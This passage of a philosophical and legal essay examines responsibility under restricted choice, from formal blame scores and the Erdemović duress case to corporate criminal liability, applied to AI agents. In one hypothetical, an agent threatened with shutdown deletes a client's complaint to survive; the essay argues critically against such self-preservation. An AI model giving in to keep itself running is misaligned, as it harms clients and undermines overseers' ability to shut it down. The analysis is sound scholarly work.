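The result changes if the operator reviews each question after the agent sends it. An operator who blocks a question is then first-order responsible. If the agent never asks, it is only second-order responsible, because the operator might have blocked the question. This is another case in which requiring a guarantee excuses too much, since the agent made no attempt to save the records.

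Responsibility also depends on what the agent knows. Naumov and Tao hold that someone who draws the wrong straw isn't responsible for the result, because they didn't know which straw to choose. By this standard, an agent that can't tell whether the filter is on has an excuse, because it has no option that it knows will work. The excuse holds even if the agent doesn't try to ask, though a reasonable person usually would.

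Two restrictions can also hide each other's effects. George, Guenov and colleagues (2026), in *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps*, measure how far one party's behaviour reduces another's workable options:

(options if the party had behaved as expected − actual options) / options if the party had behaved as expected

Suppose the office agent could delete the folder, leave it alone or ask. The developer removes the function for asking, and the filter would have discarded any question anyway. Undoing either restriction alone still leaves two workable options, so each scores 0. Undoing both gives three options, so together they score 1/3. In George and colleagues' simulation of a robot crossing a path used by seven pedestrians, the robot restricted three of them by the individual measure and all seven by the group measure. They present this only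 as a measure of causal responsibility. It counts options regardless of their value, so losing the one safe option counts no more than losing a useless one.

### Does the agent's lost blame pass to the developer?

The blame the agent loses does not necessarily pass to the developer, and assuming that it does repeats the pie fallacy. We can test that assumption by applying Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's score to both parties. With the original figures for the office case, removing the function for asking lowers the agent's score for deleting the folder from 0.54 to 0.51.

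We calculate the developer's score by comparing the risk of loss with and without the function. Suppose the agent would have asked in 90% of runs and deleted the folder without asking in the rest. With the function, the probability of loss is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.36. Without it, the agent always deletes the folder and the probability is 0.9. If keeping the function has a cost of 1 and N is 10, the developer's score is 0.54 × 0.9, or about 0.49. If the agent would have asked in only 10% of runs, the developer's score is about 0.05. The agent's score falls by 0.03 in both cases, so responsibility is not being transferred from the agent to the developer.

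The developer can also be more to blame even when the agent is no less so. If the agent would have deleted the folder anyway, the missing function doesn't excuse it, but the developer may still have been reckless to remove the function. If the developer had no way of knowing that the restriction was dangerous, the agent's blame can be reduced without any of it passing to the developer. In the experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), people who had no choice felt less responsible but apparently did not hold the AI or its developers more responsible.

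### Matthias's responsibility gap

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines unavoidably create situations in which no one is to blame, and this possibility has worried people who write about AI ever since. He holds that responsibility requires control, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely among alternatives. If you burn your house down with an ordinary candle, you are responsible because you knew how candles behave, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

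A machine that keeps learning may be outside the control of both its manufacturer and its owner. Matthias imagines a lift that adjusts its own program to the traffic in a building and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, causing her to miss a meeting, which proves expensive. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed since it left the factory, and the building's owner did not choose it. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face harms for which nobody can justly be held responsible.

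His argument is about the machine's specific behaviour. In a footnote, he accepts that the manufacturer might still be responsible for selling the lift without proper warnings. Removing an option is more like that sale, because a developer who deletes a function knows exactly what they have removed, even if they can't predict what the agent will do next. A responsibility gap is more likely with a trained disposition, because someone who rewards an agent for finishing without interruptions may not realize that this has taught it never to ask.

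*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) extends Matthias's worry to today's AI agents, arguing that users, developers and deployers all lack complete control over them. But employers lack complete control over their employees too, and they can still be to blame for bad instructions or poor supervision.

### Replies to the gap

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) divides the debate into "fatalists", who think the gap can't be closed, and "deflationists", who think existing institutions can cope with it. Several constructive proposals fall between these positions.

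According to *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026), the gap is a "mirage" that appears when people give partial responsibility to a system that can't bear any. Designers are responsible for the system's architecture, deployers for where they use it, and operators for checking its work. This division correctly identifies several human decisions that deserve scrutiny, but it doesn't show that whenever an AI agent causes harm, one of those decisions was wrong.

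*Uncovering the gap* (Llorca Albareda, 2025) argues that the problem reduces to collective agency and "many hands", where so many people contribute to a harm that it is hard to single anyone out. That is plausible when several systems restrict one another. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reports that when AI agents trigger each other's behaviour, responsibility spreads across owners, users and designers. But many hands can't explain a gap in the simplest office case, where one developer restricts one agent.

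Burgess (2026) argues in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* that whoever accepts an input and acts on it is responsible, because they could have refused it. He calls this the "Downstream Principle". An agent is therefore responsible for following a language model's bad suggestion, and its owner is ultimately responsible for the agent. The principle works best when refusing is a real option, and a restriction may remove that option. Burgess also asks whether the agent's makers promised reasonable safeguards and kept that promise, which is a better question to ask about a developer who removed a safeguard.

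### When the restriction was a reasonable precaution

Suppose outsiders had found a way to trick the office agent into emailing them client records, so the developer removed its messaging function. The agent had also used this function to ask employees about files. The developer considered the risk that the agent would mishandle files if it couldn't ask, reasonably judged the leaks to be worse, and had no safer way to stop them. The agent later deleted the only copy of a folder that an employee would have told it to keep.

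The formal definitions treat this developer the same as one who removed the function out of laziness. They show who could have prevented a harm or a gap, but not whether that person should have. Braham and van Hees's requirement of a reasonable alternative distinguishes the two developers better, since keeping a function that leaked client records was not reasonable.

The developer may still owe the clients an explanation. In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener argues that people are "strictly answerable" for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm, even if they took all reasonable care. He uses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with the driver. They are entitled to hear what happened and what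 care he took.

On this view, the developer of the messaging restriction must answer to the clients. If the restriction had been in place but hadn't affected what the agent did, like Black in Frankfurt's case, the developer wouldn't have to answer for the loss. Kiener concludes that AI creates an abundance of responsibility, since engineers, testers, executives and users may all be answerable for one accident. In practice, though, nobody can question them all, and it seems unfair to pick out a few.

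Someone who wants a person to blame will say that the gap remains. Kiener replies that if people reliably answered for the harms they contributed to, it is unclear what further need blame would serve, unless their answers revealed a fault. This reply is persuasive for the messaging restriction, because if everyone acted well, nobody deserves blame and the loss is an accident. Matthias says much the same about a remote-controlled vehicle that falls into a hole during a sandstorm on Mars.

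A restriction can also stop being reasonable. If engineers later build a channel that reaches only employees, a developer can no longer rely on the original justification for not letting the agent ask.

### The limits of guardrails

Developers often defend a restriction by calling it a guardrail, meaning a filter or monitor that stops harmful behaviour. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove that, for a language model that can produce any finite string of text, a filter can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide which outputs the policy forbids.

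Suppose a perfect filter existed. We could then decide whether any given text is forbidden by searching for a prompt that makes the model produce it and checking whether the filter blocks it. A perfect filter is therefore possible only if an algorithm can decide the policy. An algorithm can check for banned phrases, but none can determine, for every possible program, whether it would do something harmful when run. Any filter that blocks all harmful code must also block infinitely many harmless outputs.

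The theorem doesn't establish how often real filters make mistakes, or whether the harmless outputs they block matter. It also doesn't apply to every safeguard. A monitor that checks each action before an agent takes it can perfectly enforce a ban on specific commands, such as one that deletes a folder.

Amer and colleagues also make a moral claim, which they don't present as a consequence of the theorem. They argue that developers can't escape responsibility by pointing to a guardrail or to the impossibility of perfect guardrails, because someone still chose the rule, decided which errors to accept, and can change it. They also argue that blocking more isn't automatically safer, because a filter may suppress a warning or a remedy, as the filter that discarded the office agent's question did.

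This is right, though it doesn't make a developer blameworthy for every mistake a filter makes. Amer and colleagues ask developers to say what a restriction guarantees, what drawbacks it might have, and who has the information, time and authority to change it. A developer who had measured how often the mail filter blocked harmless questions, and had given employees a way to override it, could give the clients a much better answer than one who could say only that there was a filter.

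## The soldier Dražen Erdemović: restricted choice in criminal law

A threat restricts a person's choice by attaching harm to refusal, and criminal courts have to decide whether the threat excuses a crime or only reduces the punishment. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), a United Nations court, faced this question in the case of Dražen Erdemović, a 23-year-old private in the Bosnian Serb army.

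On 16 July 1995, a few days after the army captured Srebrenica, Erdemović's superiors sent him and seven other soldiers to a farm near the village of Pilica. The soldiers learned only when they arrived that buses would be bringing Muslim men and boys who had surrendered, and that their job was to shoot them. According to the appeal judgment, the ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Drazen Erdemovic* (1997), Erdemović testified that he refused at once. The man in charge told him to hand over his rifle and stand in line with the prisoners. Erdemović had a wife and a baby son, and he said he had seen a commander order someone's death for disobedience. He joined the firing squad. The squad killed some 1,200 unarmed people in about five hours, and he thought he had shot about seventy of them.

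A lieutenant colonel then ordered him to help kill about 500 more men in a public building in Pilica. Erdemović refused again, this time with the support of three comrades, and took no part. By his own account, the men in the building died anyway.

### Ten years, then five

Erdemović pleaded guilty to a crime against humanity. In the ICTY's *The Prosecutor v. Drazen Erdemovic* (1996), three trial judges sentenced him to ten years. They did not rule out duress as a complete defence, which leads to acquittal, but no independent evidence supported his account of the threat. They accepted his youth, low rank, remorse and cooperation with prosecutors as mitigating factors, but not the threat.

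On appeal, the judges voted three to two that duress is not a complete defence for a soldier charged with war crimes for killing innocent people. They also decided, by four to one, that Erdemović had not properly understood the charge when he pleaded guilty, and they sent the case to new trial judges. Before them, he pleaded guilty to a war crime instead. In the ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Drazen Erdemovic* (1998), the prosecutor agreed that he had killed under threat of death, and the new judges accepted this as fact. They sentenced him to five years, and neither side appealed, according to the International Crimes Database's *The Prosecutor v. Dražen Erdemović*.

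His halved sentence does not show that the threat halved his blame, because the charge had also changed and some of the mitigating factors, such as his being young enough to start afresh, had little to do with blame for the killings. The judges also counted the scale of the massacre against him, noting that however reluctant he was at first, he went on killing for most of the day.

### Why the majority allowed only mitigation

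One of the dissenting judges, Cassese (1997), in *Separate and Dissenting Opinion of Judge Cassese*, lists four conditions that courts almost always require before they accept duress as a defence:

- The person faced an immediate threat of severe and irreparable harm to life or limb.
- They had no adequate way of averting it.
- The crime was not out of proportion to the threatened harm.
- They had not brought the situation on themselves, for example by joining a unit that they knew committed war crimes.

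The appeal judges disagreed about whether a person who meets all four conditions can have a complete defence to killing innocent people. In their joint opinion for the ICTY (1997), Judges McDonald and Vohrah compared the criminal laws of many countries. They found general agreement that someone who commits a crime under threat of death is less blameworthy. But most countries in continental Europe allow duress as a defence to any crime, while England and most countries that inherited its law exclude murder. Since the judges found no settled international rule, they chose a rule on grounds of policy.

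McDonald and Vohrah were mainly concerned that if a threat could excuse killing, a commander could protect his men from punishment by threatening them, as a gang leader could in peacetime. They also refused to weigh one life against another, and they argued that soldiers should resist threats more firmly than civilians because their job already involves a risk of death. This last argument is weak because a soldier accepts the risk that an enemy will kill him, not that his own side will shoot him for refusing to murder prisoners.

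They denied that their rule requires people to be heroes, because judges can reduce the sentence, sometimes to nothing. Cassese replied that by convicting someone, a court declares that he should have acted differently, however lightly it punishes him. Both sides therefore agreed that duress reduces blame, but disagreed about whether it can ever remove all blame for such a killing.

### Victims who would have died anyway

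Cassese accepts that killings under duress will seldom meet the proportionality condition, since no judge can show that the killer's life was worth more than the victim's. But he thinks the choice is different if the victims will die whatever the person does. He imagines a van driver who discovers that he has brought prisoners to a place of execution. The executioners want him to be too implicated to talk, so they tell him to shoot one of the prisoners or die himself. If he refuses, the prisoners will still die, and so will he. Cassese thinks the law cannot reasonably demand this sacrifice, and that a new trial should have established whether Erdemović faced the same choice.

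The other dissenter, Judge Stephen, argues in his ICTY opinion (1997) that the English rule grew out of a different kind of case. In the best-known such case, shipwrecked sailors killed and ate a boy to save themselves. They chose between one life and another, whereas Erdemović's victims, if he told the truth, would have died whatever he did, and he could choose only whether to die with them.

Li (1997), the third judge in the majority, calls the argument absurd in *Separate and Dissenting Opinion of Judge Li* because it would justify every member of a firing squad. Each could say that the others would have killed the prisoners without him. This is a good objection to the view that overdetermination alone is an excuse. But Cassese also requires an immediate threat to the person's life, so a soldier who shot willingly would have no defence. If the commander had threatened every member of the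 squad, it would not be obviously absurd to excuse them all and convict the commander.

McDonald and Vohrah have a better objection. Most people would give in to a death threat even if refusing *would* save the victims, and a parent would probably give in to save their child. If the law should demand only what we can reasonably expect of people, it should excuse them too. Cassese's exception therefore needs a second reason, that the sacrifice would not save the victims.

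Of the three grounds of responsibility, duress mainly weakens the ability to do otherwise, leaving intention and causation in place. Lord Kilbrandon, a British judge quoted by McDonald and Vohrah, described giving in to a threat as "a calculated decision to do what he knows to be wrong". Erdemović's bullets also killed about seventy people. Cassese's exception relies on the further fact that these people would have died even if Erdemović had refused.

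The formal theories of blame disagree about how much this fact matters. If Erdemović was certain that the others would kill the prisoners, he was in the same position as the two assassins. He would then get no blame for the deaths under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's score, while Beckers would still hold him responsible for causing them. His second refusal suggests that Beckers is right. It apparently saved nobody, but it kept him from killing anyone in the building, and we think better of him for it. That doesn't mean he had a duty to die for the same result at the farm.

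The second refusal also shows that a group may have an option its members lack individually. With the support of three comrades, Erdemović could disobey and survive. A court applying Cassese's conditions would need to ask whether he could have found such support at the farm.

### English law and the International Criminal Court

In *R v Howe* (1987), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that duress is no defence to murder, for the killer or for someone who helps, although it had allowed the defence for helpers twelve years earlier. Lord Griffiths based the rule on the special sanctity of human life. The rule goes back at least to the seventeenth-century judge Matthew Hale, who wrote that a threatened man "ought rather to die himself, than kill an innocent".

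Under this rule, the defence of duress can depend on whether the victim dies. In English law, a killing can be murder even if the killer intended only serious injury. Suppose a gunman forces someone to break a stranger's leg with an iron bar. If the stranger lives, duress can be a complete defence. If the stranger unexpectedly dies of the injury, the crime is murder and duress is no defence, even though the act, the intention and the threat were the same. Murder also carries a mandatory life sentence, so an English judge has much less room for mitigation than the ICTY had. Lord Brandon, one of the judges in *Howe*, thought it neither logical nor just that duress should completely excuse lesser crimes but not even partly excuse murder.

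The Rome Statute of 1998, which founded the International Criminal Court, has a rule closer to Cassese's. It allows duress as a complete defence and does not exclude killing. The person must face a threat of imminent death or serious bodily harm, to themselves or someone else, and must act necessarily and reasonably to avoid it. They must also not intend to cause a greater harm than the one they seek to avoid. Whether this rule would have helped Erdemović depends on how a court compares the harms. Seventy deaths are a greater harm than one, but if all seventy men would have died anyway, shooting them arguably added no deaths.

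An order without a threat is a much weaker excuse. Under the ICTY's statute, a superior's order could reduce the punishment but never remove responsibility. The Rome Statute allows such an order as a defence to a war crime if the person had a legal duty to obey, did not know that the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful. Unlike duress, which depends on the person's alternatives, this defence therefore depends mainly on what the person knew.

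The rule on orders transfers to AI agents fairly well. An office agent that deletes a folder on instruction, with no sign that anything is wrong, has a good excuse. Its excuse is much weaker if it is told to destroy evidence that a court has asked for. But an agent can have a duty to refuse only if it is able to refuse, so the comparison fails for an agent in a loop that accepts only a deletion.

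### Threatening an AI agent

Suppose a manager threatens to shut down an office agent permanently unless it deletes a client's complaint, and the agent complies. Should we treat it like a person who acts under duress?

The fear of death is the weakest part of the comparison. McDonald and Vohrah would reduce a threatened soldier's punishment in recognition of human frailty. But no one chose to give Erdemović his fear, whereas a developer can influence how strongly an agent tries to avoid being shut down. It is also unclear whether a shutdown harms the agent, and it may be reversible, since someone who has kept a copy of the model can run it again.

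Cassese thinks the law should not demand martyrdom of ordinary people, but we can reasonably ask developers to build agents that would accept a shutdown rather than do serious harm. If an agent gives in because its training made it prioritize its own survival, we should ask why the developer trained it that way. Cassese's fourth condition doesn't help here because an AI agent, unlike a soldier who may have chosen his unit, did not choose its developer.

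A threat to someone else is different. If the manager threatens to hurt an employee unless the agent deletes the complaint, the agent can have a good reason to comply even if it fears nothing for itself, because deleting the complaint may be the lesser evil.

The argument that refusal would be useless applies to AI agents very often, because an operator can usually replace a refusing agent with another copy. But in Cassese's cases, this argument excuses people only because they would also have died or suffered something comparably terrible if they had refused. An agent that loses little by refusing can't excuse itself by saying that another copy would have done the same thing.

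Two of the main reasons in the dispute, one for strictness and one for mercy, carry less weight for an AI agent. The majority wanted to deter soldiers from killing and commanders from threatening them. Punishing an AI agent would deter other agents only if they responded to the example, and a developer can change their behaviour more directly by retraining them. The reason for deterring commanders still applies to the people who give the agent orders. Stephen worried that, even if mitigation spared a man any sentence, he would still bear the stigma of a murderer. That stigma matters little for an agent with no social life.

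### Diminished responsibility

An impaired mind can also make it hard for a person to act differently. Hale recognized that insanity could be partial but thought partial insanity did not excuse a crime. His Scottish contemporary George Mackenzie argued that if complete insanity removes punishment, partial insanity should reduce it in proportion.

Scottish courts came to deal with such cases by convicting the accused and recommending royal mercy. In *HM Advocate v Dingwall* (1867), Lord Deas instead invited the jury to convict Dingwall of culpable homicide, the Scottish equivalent of manslaughter, because his state of mind was an extenuating circumstance even though he was not insane. The jury could then grant leniency that previously had to come from the Crown.

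This became the doctrine of diminished responsibility, which England later adopted. It reduces murder to a lesser crime and so adds a category between murder and acquittal. Courts make finer distinctions through the sentence, which is more flexible for the lesser crime.

*R v Campbell* shows why such a category is useful. A man had killed a hitchhiker, and evidence on appeal showed that epileptic seizures had damaged the killer's frontal lobes. The damage made it much harder for him than for most people to restrain his feelings, take in information or grasp how serious his actions were, so neither full blame nor a full excuse seems right.

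Diminished responsibility can apply even when the person caused the death and intended it. The impairment weakens the person's ability to do otherwise, which philosophers such as Moore also treat as a matter of degree, and it can weaken the understanding that knowledge requires. Under current English law, the impairment must also help explain the killing, so a disorder that played no part in it is no defence, just as Black's presence doesn't excuse Jones in Frankfurt's case.

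English law is therefore more lenient towards a killer with brain damage than towards one who killed under threat of death. This may be partly justified because a gang leader can easily threaten his followers to protect them from a murder charge, but can't easily give them brain damage for that purpose. The difference largely disappears with AI agents, because a developer can train an agent to ignore a certain kind of harm almost as deliberately as a gang leader can make a threat. If the agent deserves less blame because of that training, the developer should not benefit from the reduction.

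A trained disposition resembles an impairment in some ways. For example, an agent that almost never asks before deleting files may be like someone with poor self-control. But courts judge an impairment by comparing the person with ordinary people, and there is no ordinary AI agent. We could compare the agent with the same model before the training that produced the disposition, although that version may have been worse in other ways.

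Lower blame also doesn't imply lower danger. Someone who kills because he can't control his temper may be less blameworthy than a calm killer but more likely to kill again. Likewise, a defective AI agent, such as the car that misread speed limits, may be less blameworthy but more likely to cause harm again.

### Using an innocent agent

The law sometimes treats the person who carried out a harmful act as another person's instrument. *Against Accomplice Liability* (Kaiserman, 2021) describes a woman who hands a man a gun and tells him it is loaded with blanks, though she knows the ammunition is live. She encourages him to fire at someone, he does so only to frighten them, and the victim dies. The man isn't guilty of murder, because he didn't intend to kill or seriously injure anyone. The woman can't be guilty of murder as his accomplice, because an accomplice takes part in someone else's crime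 and he committed no murder. Under the doctrine of innocent agency, a court can treat her as the killer and him as her instrument.

The man caused the death and could have refused to fire, but he lacked the necessary intention and didn't know what he was doing. The doctrine also covers agents who are incapable of guilt, such as small children, so it suits AI agents well. If someone gets an agent to wipe a hospital's only backup by telling it that the files are duplicates, we can blame the person who deceived it without first deciding whether the agent can be responsible.

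The doctrine has limits even for human agents. Kaiserman points out that the man with the gun wasn't entirely innocent, since he meant to frighten the victim. Some crimes are also impossible to commit through another person. For example, if a woman persuades a man with amnesia to marry when he has forgotten that he already has a wife, she doesn't commit bigamy herself.

The comparison becomes harder if an AI agent understands the harm and goes ahead anyway. Its user can still count as the offender if the agent can't bear guilt, and otherwise becomes an accomplice, whom English law may punish just as severely. But treating AI agents as fully responsible creates a risk for the law, because a free, deliberate and informed act by another human being can break the chain of causation. In Kaiserman's example, someone leaves a bomb with a burning fuse outside a house, the wind puts the fuse out,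 and a passing arsonist relights it. The person who planted the bomb is not guilty of the resulting murder. If courts extended this principle to AI agents, a developer or user could argue that the agent's own choice had broken the chain.

Kaiserman would replace accomplice liability with a new kind of offence, contributing to the causing of a harm, whether or not the contribution passes through someone else's act. A court could then convict the user without first deciding whether the agent was innocent. But he wants the seriousness of the offence to reflect the size of the contribution, so courts would have to measure degrees of causation, which raises all the difficulties of the river case.

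Innocent agency doesn't cover the developer who removed the office agent's function for asking, because that developer did not use the agent to destroy the records. A criminal charge would have to rest on the developer's own recklessness or negligence.

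## Bank of New England: corporate knowledge and a numerical score of culpability

Most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind, so a court that tries a company has to decide whose state of mind counts as the company's. In 1987, an American appeals court held that a bank knows everything its employees collectively know, even if no single employee knows enough to be guilty.

American banks had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 within fifteen days. According to the First Circuit's *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), one customer withdrew more than $10,000 in cash 31 times at the same branch between May 1983 and July 1984. Each time, he handed a teller two to four cheques, each for less than $10,000, and received the cash in a single bundle. The bank reported none of these withdrawals until May 1985, shortly after it received a grand jury subpoena.

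Failing to report was a felony if it was wilful and part of a pattern involving more than $100,000 in a year. The jury convicted the bank on 31 counts but acquitted the customer and two head tellers of helping it break the law.

### Adding up what employees know

The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew anything any employee had learned in the course of their work. The judge added that if employee A knew one part of the reporting rule, B another and C a third, the bank knew all three. The bank appealed, but the First Circuit called this instruction "not only proper but necessary", because large companies divide knowledge among their employees.

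The judge did not let the jury add up intentions in the same way. To find that the bank had acted wilfully, the jury needed either an employee who had wilfully failed to file a report or "flagrant organizational indifference" to the bank's duties. There was plenty of evidence of indifference. A memo, the branch manual and the reporting form contained instructions to add up a customer's transactions, and employees suspected that this customer was a bookmaker trying to avoid the rule.

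The bank objected that a jury could now convict a company of a deliberate crime just for having poor internal communications. Suppose Ann sees a customer take $18,000 but thinks only the size of each cheque matters. Ben knows the total matters but never sees the customer. Neither knows that a report is due, but they would if they pooled their information. Joseph Halpern and the computer scientist Yoram Moses call what a group would know in this way *distributed knowledge*. A person who knows both facts can act on them, but a bank can't until someone combines them. If the bank's fault is that it failed to combine them, the fault may be no worse than negligence, which the law ranks below knowledge.

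If only individual knowledge counted, a company could protect itself by restricting what its staff knew, so that no employee knew enough to be guilty. This is a reasonable argument for counting collective knowledge, but the rule on flagrant indifference already covers a company that deliberately restricts knowledge in this way, and it describes the fault more accurately than saying that the company knew.

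The case also gives only weak support for adding up employees' knowledge, because the prosecution may not have needed to do so. A former teller testified that one of the head tellers knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file a report because the man was "a good customer". In *United States v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), another federal appeals court refused to add up employees' knowledge in a civil case about false claims for government money.

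### Tesco and the directing mind

English law took almost the opposite approach in the House of Lords case *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971). A poster in a supermarket window offered washing powder for 2 shillings and 11 pence, a shilling below the usual price. One evening, an assistant found that the discounted packets were gone and filled the shelf with full-price ones without telling the store manager. The next day, a pensioner had to pay the full price and complained.

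Tesco had a defence if the offence was the fault of "another person" and the company had taken all reasonable precautions. The judges held that the store manager, who had failed to check the shelf, was "another person". They also accepted that Tesco had a proper system of training, written instructions and regular inspections, and they overturned its conviction.

The prosecution did not have to prove that Tesco knew the poster was wrong. But if we add up the employees' knowledge, as in the Bank of New England case, Tesco did know, because the assistant knew that the cheap packets had run out and the manager knew that the poster was up.

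*Tesco* became the leading case for the identification doctrine, under which a company has a guilty mind only if someone who represents its "directing mind and will" has one. An MP complained in a parliamentary debate that nobody had expected a large company to escape "simply by blaming one of its managers" (Hansard, 1971). The doctrine favours large companies over small ones, because the owner of a single shop usually makes the decisions that a large company leaves to its managers.

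In March 1987, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep, and the captain couldn't see them from the bridge. Captains had asked the company for a light to show whether the doors were shut, but managers had dismissed the idea. A prosecution of the company for manslaughter collapsed in 1990 because the case against each senior individual was too weak and English law did not allow the court to combine their failings.

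The missing light resembles the office agent's missing function for asking. In both cases, someone higher up denied whoever was doing the work an easy way to find out that something was wrong. It seems right to blame the ferry company for this, even if no single manager was guilty of manslaughter. Parliament later created an offence of corporate manslaughter that depends on how a company organises its activities.

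### Senior managers and failures to prevent

Britain has since replaced much of the old approach. HSF Kramer's *Corporate criminal liability identification doctrine extended for all offences* (2026) explains that a law in force since December 2023 made companies guilty of economic crimes that their senior managers committed within their actual or apparent authority. Section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) extended this rule to all offences from 29 June 2026. A senior manager is "an individual" who plays a significant role in managing, or deciding how to manage, the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities.

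A company has no defence under section 250, however good its precautions were. According to Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026), a company could be guilty of fraud when a senior manager steals from the company itself. The limits of the rule are uncertain because prosecutors had brought no cases under the 2023 version by July 2026.

Since September 2025, large organisations can be prosecuted for a separate offence of failing to prevent fraud. The Home Office's *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* (2024) explains that an organisation can be guilty if an employee, agent or subsidiary commits fraud intending to benefit the organisation, even if no director knew. For example, a salesperson might mislead customers to earn a commission, and in doing so increase the company's sales. The organisation has a defence if it can prove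 that its fraud prevention procedures were reasonable, or that it was reasonable to have none. The offence follows the model of earlier ones on bribery and tax evasion, according to Travers Smith's *Failure to prevent fraud guidance published* (2024).

| Route to corporate guilt | Whose conduct or knowledge counts | Are good precautions a defence? |
|---|---|---|
| American liability for employees | Any employee acting within their job, at least partly for the company's benefit | No, but they can reduce the fine |
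| Adding up knowledge | All employees together, though the prosecution must still prove any intent the crime requires | Not in themselves, but they are evidence against indifference |
| Directing mind | The few people at the top | No, if one of those people is guilty |
| Senior managers | Anyone who helps run a substantial part of the business | No |
| Failure to prevent fraud | Employees, agents, subsidiaries and others acting for the organisation | Yes, if they were reasonable |

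If a head teller wilfully failed to report a withdrawal, the bank would be guilty under the first rule. It wouldn't be guilty under the directing-mind rule, and probably not under the senior-manager rule, because a head teller at one branch doesn't manage a substantial part of a bank. The manager of a single Tesco store probably wouldn't count as a senior manager for the same reason.

Only the offence of failing to prevent fraud centres on the company's own alternatives. Under this offence, the company is at fault because it could have had better procedures. The rules on employees and senior managers transfer guilt from a person to the company, so the company can be guilty even if it could have done nothing more to prevent the crime.

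These rules work badly when an AI agent causes the harm. Section 250 requires a senior manager to be an individual, which in English law normally means a human being, so an AI agent would not count even if it ran half a company. The other rules that transfer guilt also require a human offender. If no person had the necessary state of mind, prosecutors would have to rely on offences that don't require one, or on a fault in how the company set up and supervised the agent.

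### The culpability score

American courts can convict a company for one junior employee's crime, so they need a way to distinguish a careful company from a corrupt one. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025) does this with a culpability score, which starts at 5 points for every organisation and determines the range of the fine.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Senior staff took part in the offence, condoned it or were wilfully ignorant of it | +1 to +5, depending mainly on the number of employees |
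| A recent record of similar misconduct | +1 or +2 |
| Violation of a court order or of probation | +1 or +2 |
| Obstruction of justice | +3 |
| An effective compliance and ethics programme | −3 |
| Accepting responsibility | −1 |
| Accepting responsibility and cooperating fully | −2 |
| Doing both after promptly reporting the offence, before an investigation is imminent | −5 |

The court sets the range of the fine by multiplying a base fine by a minimum and a maximum multiplier, which both depend on the score. For scores from 1 to 10, the minimum is 0.2 times the score and the maximum is 0.4 times the score, so a score of 5 gives a range of 1 to 2 times the base fine. The multipliers stop rising at 10, where they are 2 and 4. At 0 or below, they are 0.05 and 0.20.

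The base fine is the largest of three amounts: a figure from a table of offence levels, the organisation's gain, and any loss it caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) raised the figures in the table for offences committed from 1 November 2026, unless Congress objected. At offence level 24, for example, the figure rises from $3.5 million to $5 million.

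Suppose a company with 1,200 employees defrauded its customers in 2025, and the director of its largest division condoned the fraud. The base fine is $3.5 million, the amount set for offence level 24, because neither the gain nor the loss was greater. The director's involvement adds 4 points, raising the culpability score from 5 to 9. The company cooperates fully and accepts responsibility, which reduces the score to 7. The multipliers for that score are 1.4 and 2.8, so the fine is between $4.9 million and $9.8 million.

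Now suppose a junior salesperson committed the same fraud alone. The company had an effective compliance programme, discovered the fraud itself, reported it at once and cooperated. Its score is 5 − 3 − 5 = −3, and the fine is between $175,000 and $700,000. The minimum fine is 1/28 of that in the first case, although the customers suffered the same harm.

The culpability score makes sentencing more consistent, but it doesn't show that corporate blame comes in measurable units. A score of 8 produces twice the fine of a score of 4, as if the first company were twice as culpable. That comparison would only make sense if a score of 0 meant no culpability, but a company that scores 0 is still guilty and still pays a fine. The score also rewards companies for reporting the crime and cooperating afterwards, which doesn't change how much they were to blame for committing it. The Commission chose the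 numbers partly to deter crime and encourage internal controls.

Courts also often sentence organisations without using the score. They sentenced 110 organisations in fiscal year 2025 but applied the fine provisions to only 33% of them, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Quick Facts*. The provisions don't cover environmental crimes, for example, which were the most common type. Watnik (2023) cites the Commission's thirty-year review, which found that 10.4% of the offending organisations had a compliance programme but only 11, or 0.5%, received a lower score for it.

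Using AI agents instead of employees could lower a company's score. Suppose the company in the first example had replaced all but 40 of its employees with AI agents before the fraud. The director's involvement would add 1 point instead of 4, and the final score would be 4 instead of 7. The fine would fall to between $2.8 million and $5.6 million. The Commission gives larger companies more points partly because managers who tolerate crime create a greater risk of further crime in a larger company. The risk might be just as great in a company with 40 employees and thousands of AI agents.

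The score doesn't account for whether a company had few alternatives. A judge may consider the organisation's role in the offence when choosing a fine within the range, but a subsidiary's score stays the same even if its parent company left it little choice.

### A subsidiary with a powerful parent

In *Vedanta Resources v Lungowe* (2019), the UK Supreme Court considered a parent company's responsibility for what its subsidiary did. More than 1,800 Zambian villagers said that discharges from a copper mine had polluted the water they used for drinking and irrigation. They sued the Zambian company that ran the mine and its British parent, Vedanta.

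The Supreme Court had to decide only whether the case could go ahead in England, which depended partly on whether the claim against Vedanta was arguable, and it held that it was. Owning a subsidiary doesn't by itself make a parent company responsible for the subsidiary's carelessness, but the parent can owe its own duty to the people affected if it takes over, supervises or advises on the relevant operations. Vedanta had published statements about its oversight of environmental standards at its mines, which helped the villagers' case. The companies settled in 2021 without admitting liability, so no court decided whether Vedanta had breached such a duty.

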